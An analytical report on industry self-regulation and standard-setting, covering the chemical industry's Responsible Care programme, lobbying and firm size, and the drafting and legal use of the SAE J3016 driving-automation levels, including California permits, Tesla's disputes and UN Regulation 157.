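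In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the industry's output, created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no emissions limits for plants. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning its production or by using less office paper.

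Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. No third party checked the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some of this leniency was reasonable, since antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a collective agreement.

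King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the program worked. They used the reports of toxic emissions that the EPA requires from manufacturers, covering 3,606 chemical facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. More dangerous chemicals, for which a smaller spill triggers an emergency report, counted for more. A pound of arsenic, for which the threshold is one pound, counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and type of product, and counted a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than predicted.

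The firms that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, and they were dirtier than other firms making similar products. One would expect this if membership gave some cover to firms that feared lawsuits or protests, though a dirty firm also has more to learn from its peers.

King and Lenox then compared how fast members and non-members improved. One of their methods compared each firm with itself in different years, which controls for lasting differences between members and non-members. They found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster. Since members started out dirtier, and the first reductions are usually the easiest, one might have expected them to improve faster even without the program.

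The program could still have had benefits that the comparison misses. Members were supposed to audit and train their suppliers and customers, so some of the improvement may have reached non-members. The emissions measure also leaves out accidents and emergency planning, which several of the codes covered. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that this is because the whole industry often suffers for one firm's failure. Each firm can therefore benefit from the shared reputation while leaving the work to others.

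The industry later changed the program. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative responded to the criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security program now had third-party verification. Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, but credited mainly public pressure and greater efficiency.

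In a later comparison of self-regulation across industries, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King writes that the more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance. Effective programs also face pressure from campaign groups or from a government that might regulate instead. The US nuclear industry had both outside checks and outside pressure. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Because outside checks and outside threats tend to occur together, it is hard to tell how much the checks achieve alone. A company may agree to third-party audits because it expects government inspections otherwise.

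### Market power and lobbying budgets

If large firms want costly rules and can also outspend everyone else on lobbying, their industries should end up with such rules. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, found little sign that large firms have this spending advantage. They assembled nearly one million records of lobbying of the US federal government from 1999 to 2017 and compared how concentrated lobbying and sales were in each industry. The correlation was negative, and statistically significant in some of their models.

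They also found that when a firm's revenue grew, its lobbying grew by a smaller percentage, and that the largest firms in each sector did not differ significantly from the rest in this respect. In an average year, only about 39% of the top 100 firms by revenue were also among the top 100 by lobbying expenditure. On this evidence, smaller competitors have not lost their voice as industries have become more concentrated.

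The result is compatible with Macedoni and Weinberger's, because McCarty and Shahshahani measure how much firms spend, while Macedoni and Weinberger measure which side firms take. Together the studies imply that large firms often want stricter rules and that smaller firms are often able to oppose them. McCarty and Shahshahani also point out that firms have channels of influence besides lobbying, such as campaign contributions, jobs for former officials, and a government's dependence on large employers. They measured spending because they had no direct way to measure influence across more than 42,000 participants.

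Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, followed firms through mergers over the same years and reached a less reassuring result. Lobbying by both the firms and their trade associations rose after mergers, and the increases were large and persistent. A comparison across industries can miss such a change if concentrated industries differ from others in ways that also affect lobbying. Comparing firms before and after mergers can mislead too, because a company may buy a competitor when it expects a political fight.

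### Firms that change sides

Cowgill and colleagues compare firms before and after a change. The same design could also be used to study what happens to a standard when an established firm adopts a technology it once resisted, but few studies have done this. Most measure firms' size, which is a poor proxy for whether they have recently entered a market. Of two firms at the 75th percentile of sales, one may have made the same product for fifty years and the other may be new to the market that the rule covers.

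Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, note that earlier research on business and regulation mostly treated firms' positions as fixed. They propose a theory of how firms move from opposition to support over several rounds of policymaking. Kennard describes one such case. In 2004 Colorado's largest electricity provider, Xcel Energy, opposed a ballot measure requiring utilities to use more renewable energy, but voters passed it. Xcel then found that the rule burdened its competitors' older gas plants far more than its own newer equipment, and it gained market share. In 2007 it joined the successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

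Colorado's renewable energy requirement changed Xcel's interests before the company helped to make the requirement stricter. Voters had already backed renewable energy over Xcel's objections, so the stricter requirement might have passed without the company's help. The case still shows that a firm can come to favor stricter rules after losing a fight over them, a change that a survey of positions in any one year would miss.

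Lobbying reports are also a weak source on technical standards. They cover contacts with government, so a company need not file one for voting on a private committee's draft. Researchers have to gather evidence on those decisions one industry at a time.

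## Driving automation: how the six levels were written

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the car, truck and aerospace industries, first published J3016 in January 2014. J3016, the best-known standard for automated cars, sorts driving features into six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. It sets no safety requirements, but the levels could still favor one group's products over another's. When SAE began this work, carmakers were the incumbents, and Google, which had been testing self-driving cars since 2009, was the best-known entrant.

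### The committee and its first edition

SAE formed its On-Road Automated Driving committee in 2011. Barbara Wendling, an engineer at Mercedes-Benz Research & Development North America, chaired the task force on definitions. In Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means*, she recalls how the task force began. The committee saw at once that engineers, legislators and regulators needed a common vocabulary. "Self-driving" could mean a car with nobody on board or one whose driver had let go of the wheel. Roboticists used "autonomous" to mean independent of outside information, while lawyers used it to mean self-governing.

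Under SAE's rules, anyone interested may attend committee meetings, but only members vote, and they take part as individual technical experts rather than as representatives of their employers, according to a presentation by Schkade (2015). SAE then had 8,957 committee members from 2,898 companies. Taking part as individuals may weaken members' loyalty to their companies, but they still know what their employers plan to sell.

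The committee also had members from outside the car industry. In *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith mentions serving on it with experts from industry and government. The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), was 12 pages long and gave detailed definitions only for the top three levels, at which the system does all the driving while it is switched on.

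### Two government scales came first

Two government bodies had published their own scales in 2013. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had five levels, numbered 0 to 4, based mainly on who controlled safety-critical functions. An expert group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had five categories, from "driver only" to "full automation".

According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the SAE task force reviewed the German report, talked to BASt and largely adopted BASt's levels. BASt's top level was for cars that could stop safely by themselves when they reached their limits. SAE added a sixth level above it for cars with no such limits. NHTSA's Level 4 had covered both kinds of car. SAE also renamed the levels, defined more terms and added examples. The international association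 of carmakers, OICA, later aligned the German levels with SAE's and added the sixth level too.

Level 3, where a person must take over when the car signals, became the most disputed of the six levels, but BASt's German scale had an equivalent before SAE's committee wrote its own. Carmakers on the committee could therefore have influenced the choice of the German scale but not its basic structure, unless they also influenced the German experts, which is possible.

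### The driving task, the fallback and the conditions

J3016 assigns levels according to which jobs the person does and which the system does. The main job is the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching for and reacting to hazards, planning maneuvers and signaling. It does not include choosing a destination.

A second job, the "fallback", arises when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. The job is to keep driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, for example on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

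A feature's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions it is designed to work in. A maker might design a feature for divided highways in dry weather at up to 60 km/h, or for the mapped streets of one city.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
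| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (one each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

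The biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is still driving, even with both hands off the wheel, and must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the system is driving, and the person may do something else until the system prompts them to take over. SAE calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving".

J3016 does not cover features that act only for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking, although these may prevent many crashes. A Level 0 car with good emergency brakes could be safer than a Level 2 car with poor ones. The levels are also a poor guide to technical difficulty. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while Level 3 driving on open roads in bad weather is much harder.

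### The maker's intent decides the level

Suppose a carmaker develops a feature that steers a sedan and controls its speed on divided highways. If the maker expects the driver to supervise, the feature is Level 2. If the maker designs it so that the driver may read a book but must take over within seconds of a request, it is Level 3. If the car can always bring itself to a safe stop when the driver doesn't respond, it is Level 4. When the driver switches the feature off, the same car is at Level 0.

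The maker cannot turn a Level 2 feature into a Level 3 feature just by rewriting the owner's manual. A Level 3 feature has to recognize that it is reaching its limits and warn the person in time. But the level depends on what the maker designed the feature to do, even when events on the road turn out differently:

| What the maker designed | What happens on the road | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The driver supervises at all times | The car covers 50,000 km without needing help | 2 |
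| A person takes over on request | The person falls asleep | 3 |
| A person takes over on request | The car can often park itself on the shoulder, but some roads have none | 3 |
| The car handles every fallback | A test driver supervises and sometimes intervenes | 4 |
| The car drives wherever a person could | It comes to a road it cannot handle | 5 |

The first case is invented, and the other four follow examples in J3016. SAE reasons that no set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level. This is sensible up to a point, because a test can measure how often a car makes mistakes but cannot show whether its maker expected a person to catch them. The maker is therefore responsible for verifying the level. Two companies could sell cars that perform identically and assign them different levels.

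In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Wendling said that a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would risk serious liability and that its competitors would probably expose it. These risks discourage companies from claiming too high a level, but they do little to stop a company from claiming too low a level, for example by calling a feature Level 2 when it does nearly all the driving, so that the driver remains responsible.

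Products within one level can also differ greatly in safety. In the same interview, Wendling put both General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot at Level 2. Super Cruise used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention and turned itself off if not. Autopilot relied on sensing the driver's hands on the wheel, and some drivers fooled it by hanging a weight there. In May 2021, Tesla announced that it would use a cabin camera as well. J3016 required neither method. Because SAE lets anyone download J3016 free, the standard costs companies almost nothing and is of little direct use for raising rivals' costs.

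### What the revisions changed

SAE has revised J3016 three times. The 2016 edition kept the levels' original names, numbers and distinctions. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the revision clarified the differences among Levels 0 to 2 and what the taxonomy covers. It also largely replaced the vague term "driving mode" with "operational design domain" and made clear that each feature has its own level, so one car may have features at several levels.

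Some people had read the levels as a ranking. In response, the 2018 edition described them as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only names and that Level 4 is not better than Level 3.

SAE worked on the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in a joint group with members from nine countries. Wendling, who by then worked for a research consultancy, said the old text had a lot of North American jargon because its main authors were American. The new edition grew to 41 pages and introduced the terms "driver support" and "remote assistance".

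Remote assistance was one of the hardest issues, according to Wendling. A driverless car might be stuck behind a double-parked van and able to pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The car is Level 3 if someone in a control center steers it around the van with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car does the driving. The distinction mattered to entrants running driverless fleets in cities at least as much as to established carmakers, which mainly sold cars with a driver.

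Entrants also took part directly in the drafting. Daniel Smith, a former NHTSA official, managed regulatory compliance at Waymo, which grew out of Google's car project. He helped develop the 2018 and 2021 editions and, according to SAE Update (2021), also served on the main automated driving committee.

The 2021 edition is still the latest. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the project entry *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* from DIN, the German standards institute. In September 2026, the British standards catalogue still listed the ISO version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review.

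Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, interpret the revisions as a record of what engineers learned. The early text dealt with technical terms, later editions paid more attention to the people in the car, and the most recent ones added fleets and remote staff. SAE published both the standard and this report, but the changes fit the report's account. They also fit a simpler explanation, that each new group of companies needed words for its own products.

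### The dispute over Level 3

A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it signals the person to take over. The person need not watch the road but must be ready to respond. The system cannot make anyone respond, and if nobody does, the car may stop in its lane, which J3016 allows but does not require.

Wendling thought that, realistically, a Level 3 car has to manage every urgent situation itself before it hands over control, and she noted that German law already required this. A car that can do this is close to Level 4, but it is not guaranteed to always reach a safe stop, for example if something fails on a bridge with no shoulder. Some engineers have concluded that Level 3 may be harder to build than Level 4, because the designer has to plan for a distracted person as well as for the road.

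Level 3 appealed to carmakers because, unlike Level 2, it gave buyers time to do something else, in a car that still had a steering wheel and could go anywhere with a driver. Audi, Honda and Mercedes-Benz all developed Level 3 features for their ordinary models. Google decided to build a car that never needed to hand over to a person, after employees who tried its highway system stopped paying attention to the road. Ford said in 2016 that it would go straight to Level 4, and Volvo also planned to skip Level 3. But in 2022 Ford stopped backing the driverless car developer Argo AI and turned to Levels 2 and 3.

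The dispute therefore divided established carmakers from each other as well as from Google. J3016 did not settle it, because the levels do not imply an order of deployment and a company can skip one without departing from the standard. But SAE's decision to group Level 3 with driverless cars under "automated driving" helped Level 3's supporters. If SAE had based the main division on whether the car ever needs a person to take over, Level 3 would have been grouped with lane centering and cruise control. SAE had a functional reason for its choice, since a Level 3 system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on.

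### Whether a ladder favors the existing car

Critics in the social sciences argue that a numbered scale, whatever its text says, encourages people to see progress as the same car on the same roads with less and less for the driver to do. Each step takes another task away from the driver of an ordinary car. Slow shuttles on their own routes, or roads that communicate with vehicles, are hard to place on such a scale. If the critics are right, the scale suits a company that already sells cars and can add one feature at a time.

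The ladder of levels may equally suit an entrant, because the top level looks like the goal. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* has a table that gives an Audi prototype as the example of Level 3 and Google's car as the example of Level 5. Google's car drove only in areas the company had mapped, which would make it Level 4. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that Level 5 might never be achieved and that autonomy would probably always have some limits.

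In *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga criticize the levels on safety grounds, arguing that the scale is built on automating whatever the technology can do and leaving the rest to the driver. At Level 2, the rest is mostly monitoring, and engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine reliably for long. They compare the driver to a member of a two-person team who never sees the instructions, may have to finish the job without warning, and takes all the blame if it fails. They conclude that crashes such as the one that killed the Tesla driver Walter Huang in 2018 were foreseeable. They also object that J3016 assigns levels by design intent.

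Their argument is stronger against Level 2 products than against the taxonomy. Carmakers were selling such features for commercial reasons and would probably have done so even if the features had not been assigned a level. The idea of levels is also much older than J3016. Thomas Sheridan introduced it in 1978 in work on remotely controlled undersea machines, and he later said he had never meant it to prescribe design.

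Philip Koopman (2021), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, complains more narrowly that the levels describe the technology from an engineer's point of view and leave drivers unsure of their responsibilities. To complement the SAE levels, he proposed a set of modes for public use that emphasize what the driver must do. Several researchers have proposed alternatives, but none was as widely accepted as SAE's levels when *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) reviewed them.

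The committee tells its critics that J3016 describes rather than prescribes. The document calls itself "a convention based upon reasoned agreement" and says it imposes no requirements. Wendling accepted that the convention could have been different, but said it was at least comprehensive and consistent, and that people could not even have these arguments without it. She also called it an engineering document not really aimed at the public.

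This answers the charge that SAE told companies what to build, but it is less convincing on the effects of the scale. J3016's guiding principles include being useful in law, media and public discourse, so the committee had readers outside engineering in mind. SAE also described its additions to the German scale as providing "a step-wise progression through the levels", which sounds much more like a ladder than a set of names. In the 2021 text, SAE concedes that who drives and under what conditions are separate questions, which it combines in one scale for simplicity. A scale with two dimensions would have made it easier to see that a shuttle on a fixed route and a taxi in city traffic, both at Level 4, have little in common.

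### How much of the influence is on record

The best evidence that carmakers shaped the text concerns the lower levels. In November 2013, two months before the first edition, Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen began a joint research project. Its aims included writing functional descriptions of the levels and coordinating with NHTSA, according to *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, a presentation by Ford's Levasseur Tellis. In its final report, *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, the group compared the American, German and SAE scales against five factors and preferred SAE's. The carmakers then worked out in more detail what the driver and the system each do at the lower levels.

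The first edition of J3016 did not define Levels 1 and 2 in detail. The 2016 edition clarified them, and SAE International credited lessons from the carmakers' project and a European one. Carmakers were already selling products at these levels. SAE's acknowledgment is good evidence that the companies' work contributed to the standard, though not that it made the standard worse. Clearer definitions also help regulators and buyers, and the revision did not add or remove any safety requirements.

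Carmakers' employees also held important positions. Wendling was at Mercedes-Benz when she led the task force, and Andy Christensen, a Nissan engineer, drew the graphics that many people know better than the text. By March 2022, the chair was George Nicols, whose address for committee business was at Toyota. That month the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), whose members made nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, wrote to him. The Alliance worried that consumers and policymakers were confusing Level 2 with Levels 3 to 5, particularly over the driver's responsibility, and asked to discuss clearer materials or further changes to J3016.

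A clearer line could save the lives of people who trust a Level 2 car too much. When a Level 2 car crashes, it could also protect the reputation of more advanced systems and strengthen the argument that the driver was responsible. The letter is direct evidence that the industry sought influence, but SAE has published no new edition since, so the request has not yet changed the standard.

A more general influence appears in J3016's guiding principles, which include consistency with "current industry practice." A committee that follows this principle will tend to describe the products that companies already make or plan, even if no company asks it to. Readers can only infer whether individual members also pressed for wording that favored their employers. The 2021 edition names the committees that prepared it but not their members, so readers cannot trace a disputed sentence to the person who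 proposed it, as they often can with the Electrical Code.

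## Driving automation: what happened when the levels entered law

J3016 imposes no duties, but legislatures and agencies have attached duties to its levels. The most important distinction is between Level 2, where the driver must watch the road, and Level 3, where the system does. A feature's level depends on what its maker designed it to do, so the maker's description of its own product helps determine which laws apply.

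### California's permits

California passed a law on driving automation in 2012, before SAE published any levels. The law covered technology that could drive a car without a person's control or monitoring, and it exempted aids such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. In 2018 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restated this distinction in SAE's terms, defining an autonomous test vehicle as one at Level 3, 4 or 5. The regulation cited the 2016 edition of J3016, so SAE's committee could not change California's rules just by revising that document.

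Under the 2018 rules, a company needed a permit to test such a car on public roads. It also had to carry $5 million of insurance or an equivalent, train its test drivers, report each collision within ten days and file a yearly account of the times a driver had to take over. Offering the car to the public required another permit. None of these requirements applied to Level 2 cars.

Uber challenged the boundary in December 2016, when it put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars were no more autonomous than a Tesla on Autopilot because a person watched the road at all times. The DMV judged the cars by what Uber was trying to build. Within days it revoked the registrations of 16 of them, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

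Mercedes-Benz accepted Level 3 and the duties that came with it. In 2023 it received a permit to offer its Drive Pilot feature to California drivers, but only in daylight, on certain highways and at up to 40 mph. A Tesla needed no such permit to steer itself at 70 mph or through a city, because its driver was supposed to be watching the road.

### Federal crash reports

In 2021 NHTSA also drew a line between Levels 2 and 3, but companies had less to gain by staying below it. It ordered more than a hundred companies to report crashes in which an automated system had been running within 30 seconds of the impact. For Level 2 cars, they had to report only serious crashes, such as those that killed someone, set off an airbag or injured a pedestrian, while for Levels 3 to 5 they also had to report minor ones.

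In 2025 NHTSA gave companies five days to report a serious crash, up from one, and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that counted as serious only because a car needed towing. Reuters had reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to abolish the reporting requirement, which Tesla opposed. Of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by October 2024, 40 involved Teslas. The comparison is partly unfair to Tesla because its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers may never hear of some crashes. Tesla also has many more cars with Level 2 features on the road than most of its competitors.

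### Tesla's place below the line

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a conference in July 2020 that the company was very close to Level 5. That December a Tesla lawyer wrote to the DMV that its feature for city streets, which selected customers were already trying, was Level 2 and would remain so in its final release. According to a DMV memo of a meeting in March 2021, Tesla's director of Autopilot software acknowledged that a public statement by Musk did not match the engineering.

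Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argued that Tesla had misapplied J3016. A car designed to drive without supervision is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, and in their view Musk's promises showed that Tesla was designing such a car. If so, Tesla's customers were test drivers and the company needed a permit. Tesla said that the software it had released could not do the whole driving task, so the driver's supervision was part of the design. J3016 has no rule for deciding a system's level when a company's lawyer and its chief executive describe the design differently. The DMV told a state senator in January 2022 that it was reconsidering whether Tesla needed a permit, but the case it eventually won concerned advertising.

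That case ended in December 2025. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, as was a claim that the system could make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension. Tesla avoided it by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

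The decision supports Tesla's position on its cars' automation level. The DMV found the names misleading because the cars could not, and still cannot, operate as autonomous vehicles. If that is right, the cars have only driver assistance and need no autonomous-vehicle permit. The state penalized Tesla for its marketing but left its cars under the lighter regulation that applies to driver assistance.

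Tesla is still fighting the advertising decision, which it asked a court to overturn in February 2026. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. In a separate case, a federal appeals court in October threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a class, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) describes. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* covers the drivers' request that the full court reconsider. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the product had been renamed "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but not in the United States.

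### Safeguards for a watching driver

Level 2 relies on the driver's attention, but US safety standards did not require cars to have safeguards that check it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024. It assessed, among other things, whether a car monitored both the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its warnings escalated, and whether the system would work with the seat belt unfastened.

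The IIHS rated the safeguards on 11 of 14 systems poor. GM's Super Cruise and one of two Nissan systems rated marginal, and only a Lexus system was acceptable. Both Tesla systems rated poor, but so did systems from BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo. Most established firms had evidently not installed strong safeguards, despite their long experience of making cars. The IIHS president, David Harkey, noted that no system did well in every category, but that at least one did well in each and that a software update might fix some of the faults. Cost was therefore probably not the main obstacle to better safeguards for every company.

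The ratings have no legal force, though carmakers care about them because buyers do. In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, however, a 2024 regulation on "driver control assistance systems", which covers Level 2, requires cars to monitor the driver's engagement. The task force behind it had a chairman from NAMI, a Russian automotive institute, and a secretary from AVERE, the European association for electric transport, according to *Introduction of the Draft UN Regulation on Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS)* (Bocharov and Van Impe, 2024).

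### Bills that favored carmakers

GM entered the field in March 2016 by buying Cruise, a San Francisco company that was developing self-driving cars. That December GM's home state, Michigan, passed laws that allowed cars without drivers on public roads and created a special class of driverless ride service that only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" could run.

Technology firms objected to early drafts, and the final text allowed a company that had not previously sold cars to qualify if it had made automated vehicles certified to federal standards, driven them at least a million miles on public roads with test drivers and obtained $10 million of insurance. Google's cars had covered about two million miles by then, so the mileage rule was no obstacle. A start-up would have had to spend years and a great deal of money to meet it. In economists' models, large firms tolerate this kind of fixed cost,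 but small ones do not.

In 2017 GM backed similar bills in other states, including Georgia, Illinois, Maryland and Tennessee. It argued that a company that builds the whole car already answers to federal regulators, has to recall defective vehicles and can be held responsible if something goes wrong. This is a serious argument for a passenger service, since a young software company may not have the money to compensate the people it injures.

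Waymo, Uber and Lyft opposed the bills. Waymo, formerly Google's car project, fitted its driving system to minivans bought from Chrysler, and under a narrow definition it could have needed a carmaker's cooperation to run a service. The companies complained that the bills would shut out developers with extensive testing experience. A legislature worried about compensation could instead have required insurance from everyone. Georgia did roughly this in May 2017, when it passed a law that required registration and extra insurance but did not reserve driverless cars for carmakers.

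The bills loosened the law on driverless cars but limited who could operate under the new rules. They set no test of how well a car had to drive, so the limit on operators was their main safety measure.

### UN Regulation 157

Governments agree on common vehicle regulations at a UN forum in Geneva. Authorities in participating countries approve a model before its maker can sell it, and the other countries accept that approval. The United States does not take part, because American carmakers certify their own cars.

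In June 2020 the forum adopted Regulation 157, the first binding international rule for Level 3. It covers automated lane keeping on highways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice means traffic jams. According to Mondaq's *UN Regulation on Level 3 Lane Keeping System*, the main conditions are that the driver is belted in and available to take over, a data recorder is working, and the road bars pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*.

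Only governments vote in the forum, but companies took part in the drafting from the beginning. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions*, an archive of the drafting group's papers, shows that Germany proposed changes to the existing steering rules at the first session in 2015. OICA, the carmakers' association, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, supplied advice on regulation and a list of uses for the technology. In 2019 the two associations submitted a paper on how drivers should switch the system on and off. Japan and Canada also submitted papers. A German official served as the group's secretary.

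Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, four months before the original regulation took effect. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, France, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom were among the rather supportive countries. Switzerland objected that it was already revising its traffic rules around 60 km/h, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the change. At the same meeting, the carmakers' association asked to extend the regulation to heavy vehicles.

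A special group then spent more than a year on the conditions for higher speeds, including following distances, how far ahead the sensors must detect objects, and how a car should slow down if its brakes or sensors are impaired. The amendment of June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, but added requirements for data recording and for responding to emergency vehicles. In *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), FEMA, the European motorcyclists' federation, insisted that motorcycle safety must come first when automated cars change lanes at high speed.

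Mercedes-Benz had received Germany's first approval under the regulation in December 2021, so Germany was pressing for a change that would benefit one of its largest companies. Commercial interest explains the votes of other countries less well. Denmark and Norway supported the change although they have no large carmakers, while Japan and the United States, which have several, did not. The higher speed limit could also improve safety, because a slow car on a fast highway is a hazard. Carmakers clearly influenced the regulation, but the higher limit came with more requirements for what a car must be able to do.

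### A pledge, a rule and a lawsuit

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) falls outside the levels, but it allows a direct comparison between a commitment carmakers chose and one a regulator imposed. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised NHTSA and the IIHS that they would make AEB standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. The IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 28,000 crashes by 2025, and NHTSA estimated that it would make AEB standard three years sooner than a formal rule would. Consumer groups had petitioned for a binding standard and distrusted a promise with no penalty for breaking it.

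The companies largely kept their promise, and all 20 had met it by the end of 2023. But the promise set a low standard for the brakes. Congress told NHTSA in 2021 to write a braking rule, and the agency finished it in April 2024.

| | Pledge of 2016 | Rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact in tests in daylight and darkness |
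| Deadline | September 2022 | September 2029 |
| If a company fails | Bad publicity | Recalls and fines |

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year at a cost of about $23 per car. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule. The group's chief executive, John Bozzella, had argued that stopping from 62 mph without contact was practically impossible with available technology and that cars would brake unexpectedly, which could cause rear-end crashes.

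In November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking rule by two years, to September 2031 for large carmakers and 2032 for small ones. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* justifies the delay with preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for comments on whether the rule is practicable, so it may weaken the requirements as well as postpone them. The test results lend some support to the carmakers' complaint, but they are also what one would expect, because companies have little reason to meet a standard years before they must and NHTSA issued the rule to make brakes better than they already were.

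*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reproduces a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group found the delay especially odd because the same department is speeding up the approval of autonomous cars, which rely on automatic braking.

### Rules for cars with no driver

By 2026 governments were writing rules for the driving system itself. That June the UN forum adopted its first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a company must have an audited system for managing safety, show that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, monitor them after sale and record data. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they could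 cover cars without a steering wheel or pedals.

These rules specify much less about particular maneuvers than Regulation 157 and rely more on evidence from the maker, so much depends on the auditors. They may favor large firms, which can more easily afford the paperwork, but they should also help any developer that wants to sell in several countries. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that each country must still put the global regulation through its own rulemaking. China, which says it led the drafting of the core text, is preparing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

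The United States still had no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. In September the Department of Transportation promised the first one in a national strategy that also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers". One such barrier is the brake pedal requirement, which NHTSA proposed in June to drop for cars at the higher levels, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Until the rules change, a company needs an exemption to run a car without pedals. Amazon's Zoox obtained one in the summer of 2026. Tesla deployed its Cybercab in Austin without going through the exemption process, and Techdirt reported in September that NHTSA was investigating.

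### Who gained

| Rule | What tightened | What loosened | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
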